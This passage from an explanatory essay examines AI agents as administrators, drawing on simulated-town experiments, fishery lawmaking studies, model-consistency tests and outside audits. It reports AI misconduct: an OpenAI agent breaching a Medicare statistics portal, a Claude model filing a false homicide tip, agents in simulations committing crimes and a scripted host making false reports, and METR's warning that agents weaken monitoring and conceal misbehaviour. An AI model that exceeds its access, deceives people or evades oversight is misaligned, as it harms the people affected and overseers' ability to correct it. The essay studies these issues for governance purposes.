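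The published figures cover one run per town. Akkil and colleagues write that they ran each version several times with broadly similar results, but that the numbers varied. Even the single-run count is uncertain, because their breakdown of the mixed town's crimes by agent adds up to 237, not 352. They also chose cheap versions of the models, and newer models have since overtaken all four. The table is therefore a poor guide to which company's AI would behave best today. Gizmodo pointed out that Emergence AI sells the "formally verified safety architectures" that it concluded autonomous systems need.

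### Blocking a crime or punishing it

Emergence AI did not publish the program that ran its towns, so *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) rebuilt the town from the published instructions, constitution and logs. This version was smaller, with 39 tools and two or three simulated days per run, and it counted intimidation as a fourth crime. Every agent used a Grok model because Grok's town had been among the most violent and had died out fastest. The researchers ran four studies, with 79 runs in all. They pre-registered each study, fixing their hypotheses and methods before the main runs began, and listed any later changes.

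The researchers compared two ways of dealing with crime. An operator can block harmful acts, so an agent that tries to punch a neighbor fails. Or it can let the punch land, wait for someone to report it, and punish the offender. Bartle distinguished operators from governments in the same way.

In eight runs across the first two studies, the software blocked all 124 attempted crimes. One of the eight towns still collapsed because its agents ran out of energy. Keeping a signed record of every action, without blocking or punishment, made no meaningful difference.

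Punishment did much worse. In the second study, agents committed 191 crimes over five runs with no enforcement, 267 with ordinary punishment and 260 with punishment based on the signed record. The test was hardly fair, though, because agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime and rarely did. In the third study, agents could report from anywhere and made about one report for every three crimes.

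The third study also compared two standards of proof. In five runs, the software accepted a valid report about as often as police in New South Wales resolve that type of crime, and it upheld 42 percent of reports. In the other five, it checked each report against the signed record and upheld 92 percent. Agents committed 154 crimes under the police-style standard and 118 when the software checked the record.

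One agent, Anchor, committed 233 of those 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 punishments. After a punishment, the typical offender committed its next crime within one simulated hour. One possible reason is that crime still paid. An intimidation earned 80 points of influence, which raised an agent's wages, and a proven report cost 210 points. The average cost of a crime was therefore:

*chance of a report × chance of proof × 210*

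If victims report one in three intimidations and proof is certain, the expected loss is about 69 points, less than the 80 gained. Under the police-style standard, where 48.6 percent of reported intimidations are proved, the expected loss is about 34 points. To make intimidation unprofitable, victims would have had to report 38 percent of cases if proof were certain, and 78 percent under the police-style standard.

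But the other nine agents had the same incentives and rarely broke the law. When the researchers removed the effects of influence in the second study, crime did not clearly fall. Anchor's instructions are a better explanation. They were to "manufacture productive conflict" and included physical confrontations as a suggestion, and Anchor treated being reported as more conflict in its reasoning. The punishment didn't change those instructions, so an operator with an agent like Anchor would do better to rewrite them than to fine it again.

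Punishment may have restrained the agents other than Anchor. They committed 28 crimes under the police-style standard and 11 under the signed record. But the researchers had told agents in the record runs that a reported crime was always proven, and that announcement may have reduced crime as much as the proof itself did. Reporting was also risky, because offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

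Blocking avoids that risk because it doesn't depend on victims coming forward, but it covers only acts that software can identify in advance, so someone would still have to judge other cases. In one run that allowed a fixed number of each crime, agents reached the limit on intimidation and switched to punching. Blocking would also have let through the false pleas for credits in Claude's town, since they were ordinary messages that happened to be untrue.

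### When the host cheats

In the first three studies, a single honest engine applied the rules. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledged that a plain central log could have provided the same proof as their signed record, and that a simpler guard could have blocked the same crimes. The case for a shared record depends on the fourth study, in which the residents had reason to distrust the host.

The researchers divided the ten agents among three organizations. Organization C had four, including Anchor, and A and B had three each. In half of the 20 runs, C was the central host: it decided which actions to allow, kept the only log and judged every report. In the other half, all three organizations held copies of the record and checked each action themselves. An agent's action took effect only if both other organizations accepted it, and a report succeeded only if both organizations that the accused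 did not belong to found the crime in the record.

C behaved honestly in half of each set of runs. In the rest, it favored its own agents and made false reports against the others. The researchers scripted this cheating, so the runs give no evidence of how often a real host or an AI system would cheat.

| Who kept the record | C's conduct | Crimes | Genuine complaints upheld | False reports upheld |
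|---|---|---|---|---|
| C alone | Honest | 0 | No crimes | None made |
| C alone | Cheating | 71 | 0 of 42 | 55 of 55 |
| All three | Honest | 0 | No crimes | None made |
| All three | Cheating | 0 | No crimes | 0 of 55 |

While C was honest, its central system protected everyone as well as the shared record did. When C cheated, it allowed 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints about them and upheld all 55 of its own false reports, each of which got an innocent agent punished. The shared record prevented both the crimes and the wrongful punishments.

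C's favoritism did not even benefit most of its own members. Anchor committed all 71 crimes, 39 of them against other agents in C, and those agents filed 15 of the complaints that C rejected. EVE's operator faced a similar conflict, as it alone held the records of its employee's misconduct and could keep quiet about it.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues expected these results from the design and used them to check that the experiment was working, so the results are more a demonstration than a discovery. Their real predictions were that residents would stop reporting crimes once their complaints had no effect, and would perhaps retaliate. Instead, agents in A and B filed three complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, while crimes against them rose from 11 to 21. They did not retaliate, and nobody proposed expelling an agent from C.

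The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the researchers' claim that people can't rely on current agents to notice or correct a dishonest host. Even when C was cheating, the researchers told every agent in its instructions that the system blocked crimes and that "A reported crime is proven from the record". The agents may have kept complaining because they had been told that complaining worked. The runs also lasted only two simulated days, which left little time for suspicion to build.

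Two of the researchers designed the record system and all three designed the language for its rules, so they had an interest in its success. They limited the effect of this interest by pre-registering the studies and publishing every run, the code and the data. But they also chose which problems to test. For example, the rule that both other organizations must agree to an action would seem to let any one organization halt the town by refusing, but C never refused valid actions. Two organizations working together could apparently also get a false report upheld against the third. The agents had no way to attack the software, and the researchers have not yet published an outside security audit.

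A shared record also reduces privacy, because every party receives a copy of every entry. That may be acceptable for trades between companies, but a platform like Roblox could hardly give several organizations copies of children's messages. It would have to share less, perhaps only the penalty, the rule and a sealed copy of the evidence that an independent reviewer could open.

### Laws written as code

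Neither town's agents wrote the software that enforced their laws. Rehm's (2026) GovSim-SelfGovern study, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let agents write such software in a simulated fishery. Five agents fished a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needed seven fish a round. After each round, the remaining fish doubled, up to the lake's capacity. From a full lake of 100 fish, the group could take 50 a round indefinitely, more than the 35 it needed. In the harshest version, capacity fell to 56, which allowed a sustainable catch of 28 a round, enough for only four of the five agents.

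Agents could propose laws as short computer programs that changed catch limits, moved savings or removed a member. Software tested each program on a copy of the fishery and showed voters its immediate effects. If a majority approved, the program ran in every later round. This solved one of LambdaMOO's problems, since no wizard had to turn a proposal written in English into code after the vote.

When fish were plentiful, 75 percent of communities with lawmaking lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5 percent without it. Each condition had 40 runs, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. Lawmaking hardly helped in the harshest version, where one community in 40 succeeded with it and none did without it.

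The agents proposed laws that might have saved most of the group, but voted them down. To find out why, Rehm took one law that removed a member and showed it to agents in different forms. Only 8 percent of ballots approved it when the preview named the agent who would be removed immediately, compared with 55 percent when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. Showing voters the full program did not close the gap, even though most of them correctly described the removal in their own words.

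This is a warning for any operator that plans to show voters what a law will do. A preview based on today's conditions can make a harsh law look harmless because nobody has triggered it yet. Voters should also see what the law would do in a shortage, or to an unpopular member. Whoever designs the preview has some of the power that Jagex has when it writes RuneScape's poll questions.

The agents' willingness to sacrifice themselves was even less stable. A single sentence of framing could raise support for their own removal from 2.5 percent to 91 percent. Emergence AI had called it a milestone when an agent named Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal, but Rehm's result is a good reason not to infer much about an agent's character from one such vote.

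Giving the group a reserve worked better than asking who should leave. With 100 units in a common treasury from the start, 27.5 percent of communities survived the harshest version without starvation, and most of those kept all five members. The agents still had to pass laws to distribute the reserve. Letting a single agent enact laws without a vote raised the rate of survival without starvation to only 15 percent, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

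An outside designer may write better rules than the residents, but only for conditions it has anticipated. *Internal vs. External* compared rules that agents agreed on among themselves with rules an optimization program developed for them. Over 180 runs, the program's rules did better where agents had to cooperate for a common benefit. But when the researchers changed a shared fund so that every four coins paid in returned only three, the program's rules still forced agents to contribute and produced the worst results of any method. A town that uses such rules needs a way to suspend them when conditions change.

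### Agents as stand-ins for people

Small differences in design can produce very different societies. On October 30, 2026, the startup investor Y Combinator and Olam Labs published "Agents in Games", which placed 50 agents in Minecraft. Morooka (2026), in *50体のAIに『マインクラフト』で文明づくりさせたらどうなるか。“ビビリお役所仕事集団”が誕生した*, reported that the agents slid into something like bureaucracy, whereas there was arson in Gemini's town. The two experiments differed in too many respects to show whether the models, the number of agents or the game caused the difference.

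*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) isolated the effect of the rules by having four buyers and four sellers trade the same goods at the same values, changing only the method of exchange. Agents achieved 88.6 percent of the possible gains from trade when a central procedure matched all the bids at once, but only 56.4 percent when they bargained in pairs. The best method also depended on the model. Gemini achieved 100 percent under central matching but 35.2 percent in an auction where agents acted one at a time, so someone who saw only the auction might have concluded that Gemini was bad at trading.

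Simulations are therefore most useful for testing a mechanism before people depend on it. An operator can check whether a block covers every route to the same harm, or whether one dishonest party can corrupt the record, and then repeat the test hundreds of times. Repetition is necessary because results can vary widely under identical rules. With CoordX's cheating host, the number of crimes ranged from 4 to 32 per run. For a society made up of AI agents, such as Moltbook, these tests also give fairly direct evidence about the residents, as long as the tests use the same models and instructions.

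The simulated towns are much weaker evidence about people. Anchor was not deterred by 54 punishments because its instructions rewarded conflict, whereas a human player may fear losing an account, a reputation or the company of friends. The agents in CoordX's town kept trusting a host that had never upheld one of their complaints, but many of EVE's players left within weeks in 2011 once they decided that the company had stopped listening.

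## Where an AI administrator differs from a games company

A company that hands moderation to an AI system replaces staff who might take bribes, favor friends or give up under abuse. But the company still owns the servers and has reasons to hide its mistakes. Few AI systems have governed people publicly, and much of the evidence from 2026 concerns agents that companies were testing or using for other work.

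### Favors and repeated errors

An AI administrator has no friends in an alliance, unlike the EVE developer who took blueprints for his own corporation. Users can still manipulate it, much as some Roblox players get past the chat filter by trying one spelling after another. Its owner can also tell it to favor somebody, like the dishonest host in CoordX's town. With human staff, the owner would have to trust all of them to keep quiet, but a model may need only one extra line in its instructions.

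An AI system can also overstep when nobody has offered it anything. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so a released model might have stopped. Rules against corruption wouldn't catch this misconduct, because the agent was only trying to finish its job.

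Errors also spread differently. A human moderator who misunderstands a phrase misjudges only her own cases, and a colleague may notice. Copies of one model tend to share the misunderstanding. If the copies judge a million cases a day and the phrase appears in one case in a thousand, they will make a thousand wrong rulings a day. But engineers can correct every copy at once, which no company can do with its staff.

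Appealing an AI administrator's decision to a different company's model helps less than one might hope, because models from different companies can fail on the same question. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each question came in four similar versions. In one spatial reasoning group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the models failed the other three versions only 11 times in 324 attempts.

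People make different mistakes from AI models. In an earlier, larger set of questions, people did best on pictures and worst on mathematical tasks, while the models did the reverse. A person is therefore probably better at checking an AI ruling than another model, even if the model is more accurate overall.

### Treating like cases alike

Users may expect software to be more consistent than tired moderators. Kelly and colleagues came close to testing this by asking each model each question six times. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each, a total of sixteen correct answers. The same five models averaged 85.8 percent.

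| Model | Right on one try | Mixed results over four tries at one question | Right on all sixteen tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 0.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 2.3% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 3.8% | 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 13.1% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 31.0% | 18.6% |

The third column is the share of questions that a model would get right at least once in four tries but not every time. (Refusals count as failures, which lowers the Claude figures somewhat.)

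GPT-6.2 Astra was very consistent on identical questions and nearly always repeated its mistakes. It lost points mainly by failing one version of a question and passing the others. An administrator like this could punish one player and pardon another for the same act because witnesses had described it differently. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite could decide the same player's case differently by chance, on exactly the same evidence. This matters because an operator that checks billions of messages a day will want a small, cheap model.

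The nine best models also did better with text than with pictures, passing the sixteen-try test on 83 to 97 percent of text questions but only 64 to 89 percent of those with pictures. These results are more encouraging for chat moderation than for judging the combined scenes that trouble Roblox.

These figures exaggerate everyday inconsistency, because the researchers kept only questions that had already made some model fail. People aren't perfectly consistent either. They answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly on one attempt. If every attempt carried the same independent risk of error, they would get sixteen in a row right only 21 percent of the time:

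*0.908¹⁶ ≈ 0.21*

The real figure would probably be higher, since mistakes cluster on harder questions, and nobody asked people to answer repeatedly. An operator that replaces its moderators with a good model may well treat users more evenly, but it shouldn't promise to treat them identically.

Operators can also check for inconsistency in a way that courts can't. Before imposing a permanent ban, an operator could give the model four versions of the same evidence, with the names changed and the paragraphs reordered, and send the case to a person if the rulings differ. When one of the twelve best models in the study failed any version in a group, it failed just one version 61 to 85 percent of the time. Comparing the rulings would therefore often have exposed the error, though running four versions costs about four times as much as running one.

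### Reasons and re-runs

An AI administrator can easily write out its reasons for every ruling, but those reasons may not be what produced the ruling. Kelly and colleagues counted 132 cases, mostly from small models, in which a model made a mistake in a simple procedure on text. In 42 of them, the model worked out the right result step by step and then gave a different final answer. The count is approximate because another model did the labeling.

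A careful reader would catch that mismatch, but would find it much harder to catch a tidy justification for a ruling that the model reached on other grounds. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, argued in March 2025 that developers need models' reasoning to be readable and faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Agents have since weakened their own monitoring, and in October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior.

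Human administrators also give pretexts, as Peter Ludlow suspected Electronic Arts of doing when it banned him over a link. Nobody could rerun that decision with a less troublesome customer in his place, but an examiner can do almost exactly that with an AI system. If the system bans a player and cites a threat, the examiner can delete the threat from the chat log and run the case again. If the system still bans the player, the threat was not the whole reason. The examiner can also swap the names of two alliances and see whether the verdict changes.

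For this to work, the operator has to keep the evidence, the instructions, the settings and the model itself. Companies replace models quickly. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash, then new, to help select their questions in the summer of 2026. They couldn't include it in their results later that year because Google had retired it and was sending its requests to a successor. European law gives users at least six months to appeal, and the model that banned them may be gone by then.

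### Eighty days to tell anyone

Records help only if somebody looks at them. OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal early on June 19, 2026. Its security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff didn't see the email for almost 36 hours, and the Prime Minister's office didn't hear of the breach until nine days after the email was sent. Information Age took these dates from almost 100 pages of documents, which the government tabled in parliament after a senator asked for them.

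On July 18, a month after the Medicare breach, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The company notified the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

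| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | June 19 | July 18 |
| Company told the agency affected | September 10 | October 7 |
| Delay | 83 days | 81 days |

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He was right, but the delay had two parts that call for different remedies. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover what its agent had done, which calls for better monitoring. It then waited at least 29 more days to tell the agency. It may have spent some of that time checking the facts, but a reporting deadline would have limited the wait. CCP had only the second problem, because it knew about its developer's cheating but hid it until a leak forced it to confess.

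These cases show how slowly companies can notice and report an agent's actions, but not how often an AI administrator would do harm, because neither agent was administering anything. The operator would learn of some of an administrator's mistakes at once, because a player who can't log in will complain. But a player may never know that the administrator is reading their private messages or quietly raising their prices unless the operator checks.

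### What METR could see and publish

An outside examiner can look for what the company has missed or left out. In 2026 METR reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. Two of these reviews concerned how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which has little to do with users, but they show how much an invited examiner can accomplish.

In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the size and framing of a survey the report relied on. Much of the other evidence was not public either, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

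The August report shows more clearly why access matters. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in the private version, which METR read, Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, since Anthropic's best estimate was just below 2 and it thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but it left out the possibility that the true factor was above 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's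 early warning threshold.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR then studied the question itself, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and said a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

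In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check it. Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had weaker terms for their earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

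METR was in a much stronger position than EVE's internal affairs unit, whose head worked for the company he investigated. METR could tell the public that a company's private account was less reassuring than its published one. But it depended on Anthropic's invitation, and readers have to take much of its main conclusion on trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted the redactions as a condition of getting any report and suggested that Congress subpoena the company.

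The commercial argument for keeping rulings secret would be weaker for an AI administrator than for a games company. A rival learns little about building a better model from a list of ten thousand bans and the reasons for them. Privacy is a better argument for secrecy, but examiners can often protect it by removing names. Examiners should test the monitoring as well as the rulings. In 2026, METR published the results of two such tests, each lasting three weeks, at Anthropic and OpenAI. Both found new vulnerabilities.

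### Who answers for the decision

CCP made dismissal the fixed penalty for staff who cheated. An AI administrator has no salary, savings or career to lose. Its operator can retrain or delete it, but that fixes a fault without giving anyone a reason to prevent the next one. In CoordX's town, Anchor kept offending through 54 punishments.

A sanction therefore has to fall on somebody who could have prevented the harm. In a company, that is the firm, which chose the model, wrote its instructions and decided how thoroughly to test it. In a public service, it is the official who approved the system's use. If either can escape blame by pointing at the AI, they can save money on testing without facing any penalty. Albanese understood this when he took his complaint about the Medicare delay to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

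A firm that rents its model from a developer may argue that it could not have found the fault, because only the developer can inspect the model closely. That is a good reason to let the firm recover its costs from the developer afterwards, but not to make an injured user work out which company was to blame before either pays.

Heavy penalties could also discourage companies from looking for problems. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it searched its old records, and a company that expected a ruinous fine for every discovery might search less. Regulators can reduce this risk by treating prompt reports leniently and concealment harshly.

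The official who answers for an AI administrator should have the power to switch it off. Punishing an employee who has to approve hundreds of AI rulings an hour would protect the manager who set that pace.

### When the service is not a game

Wrongly stopping somebody's welfare payments can do far more harm than suspending a player from League of Legends for three days. The person can lose their home, and winning an appeal two months later won't get it back. Leaving is already a weak option for players, and people under a bad benefits system hardly have it at all, because few can move to another country.

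This changes when the review should happen. A games company can reasonably ban a suspected cheat first and hear the appeal later, because a cheat who stays in the game will keep spoiling other people's matches. A welfare agency should usually keep paying until a person has reviewed the case. Some money will go to people who aren't entitled to it, but the state can bear that loss more easily than a family can bear a month without income. Roblox creators can already lose their earnings to a mistaken ban, and someone who depends on a single platform for a living likewise needs to see the evidence before the penalty takes effect.

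Secrecy is also harder to defend. Most players can accept Riot's refusal to say how it detects sabotage, but a person who loses a benefit or a job needs to know which rule they broke to contest the decision. If an AI system wrongly locks somebody's digital identity, they may be unable even to log in to appeal, or to reach their bank or doctor. Digital identity services therefore need an office where people can prove who they are to a human employee.

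Games companies also have better evidence. Whatever a character does in a virtual world happens on the operator's servers, so a complete and honest log can settle whether one player took another's sword. A welfare agency has to judge facts that no server recorded, such as whether two people live as a couple or how far somebody can walk. If the file is wrong, an examiner who reruns the decision could get the same unjust result every time. The claimant usually knows what is missing from the file, so she needs a hearing before the ruling, with someone who can ask her questions and correct the file.
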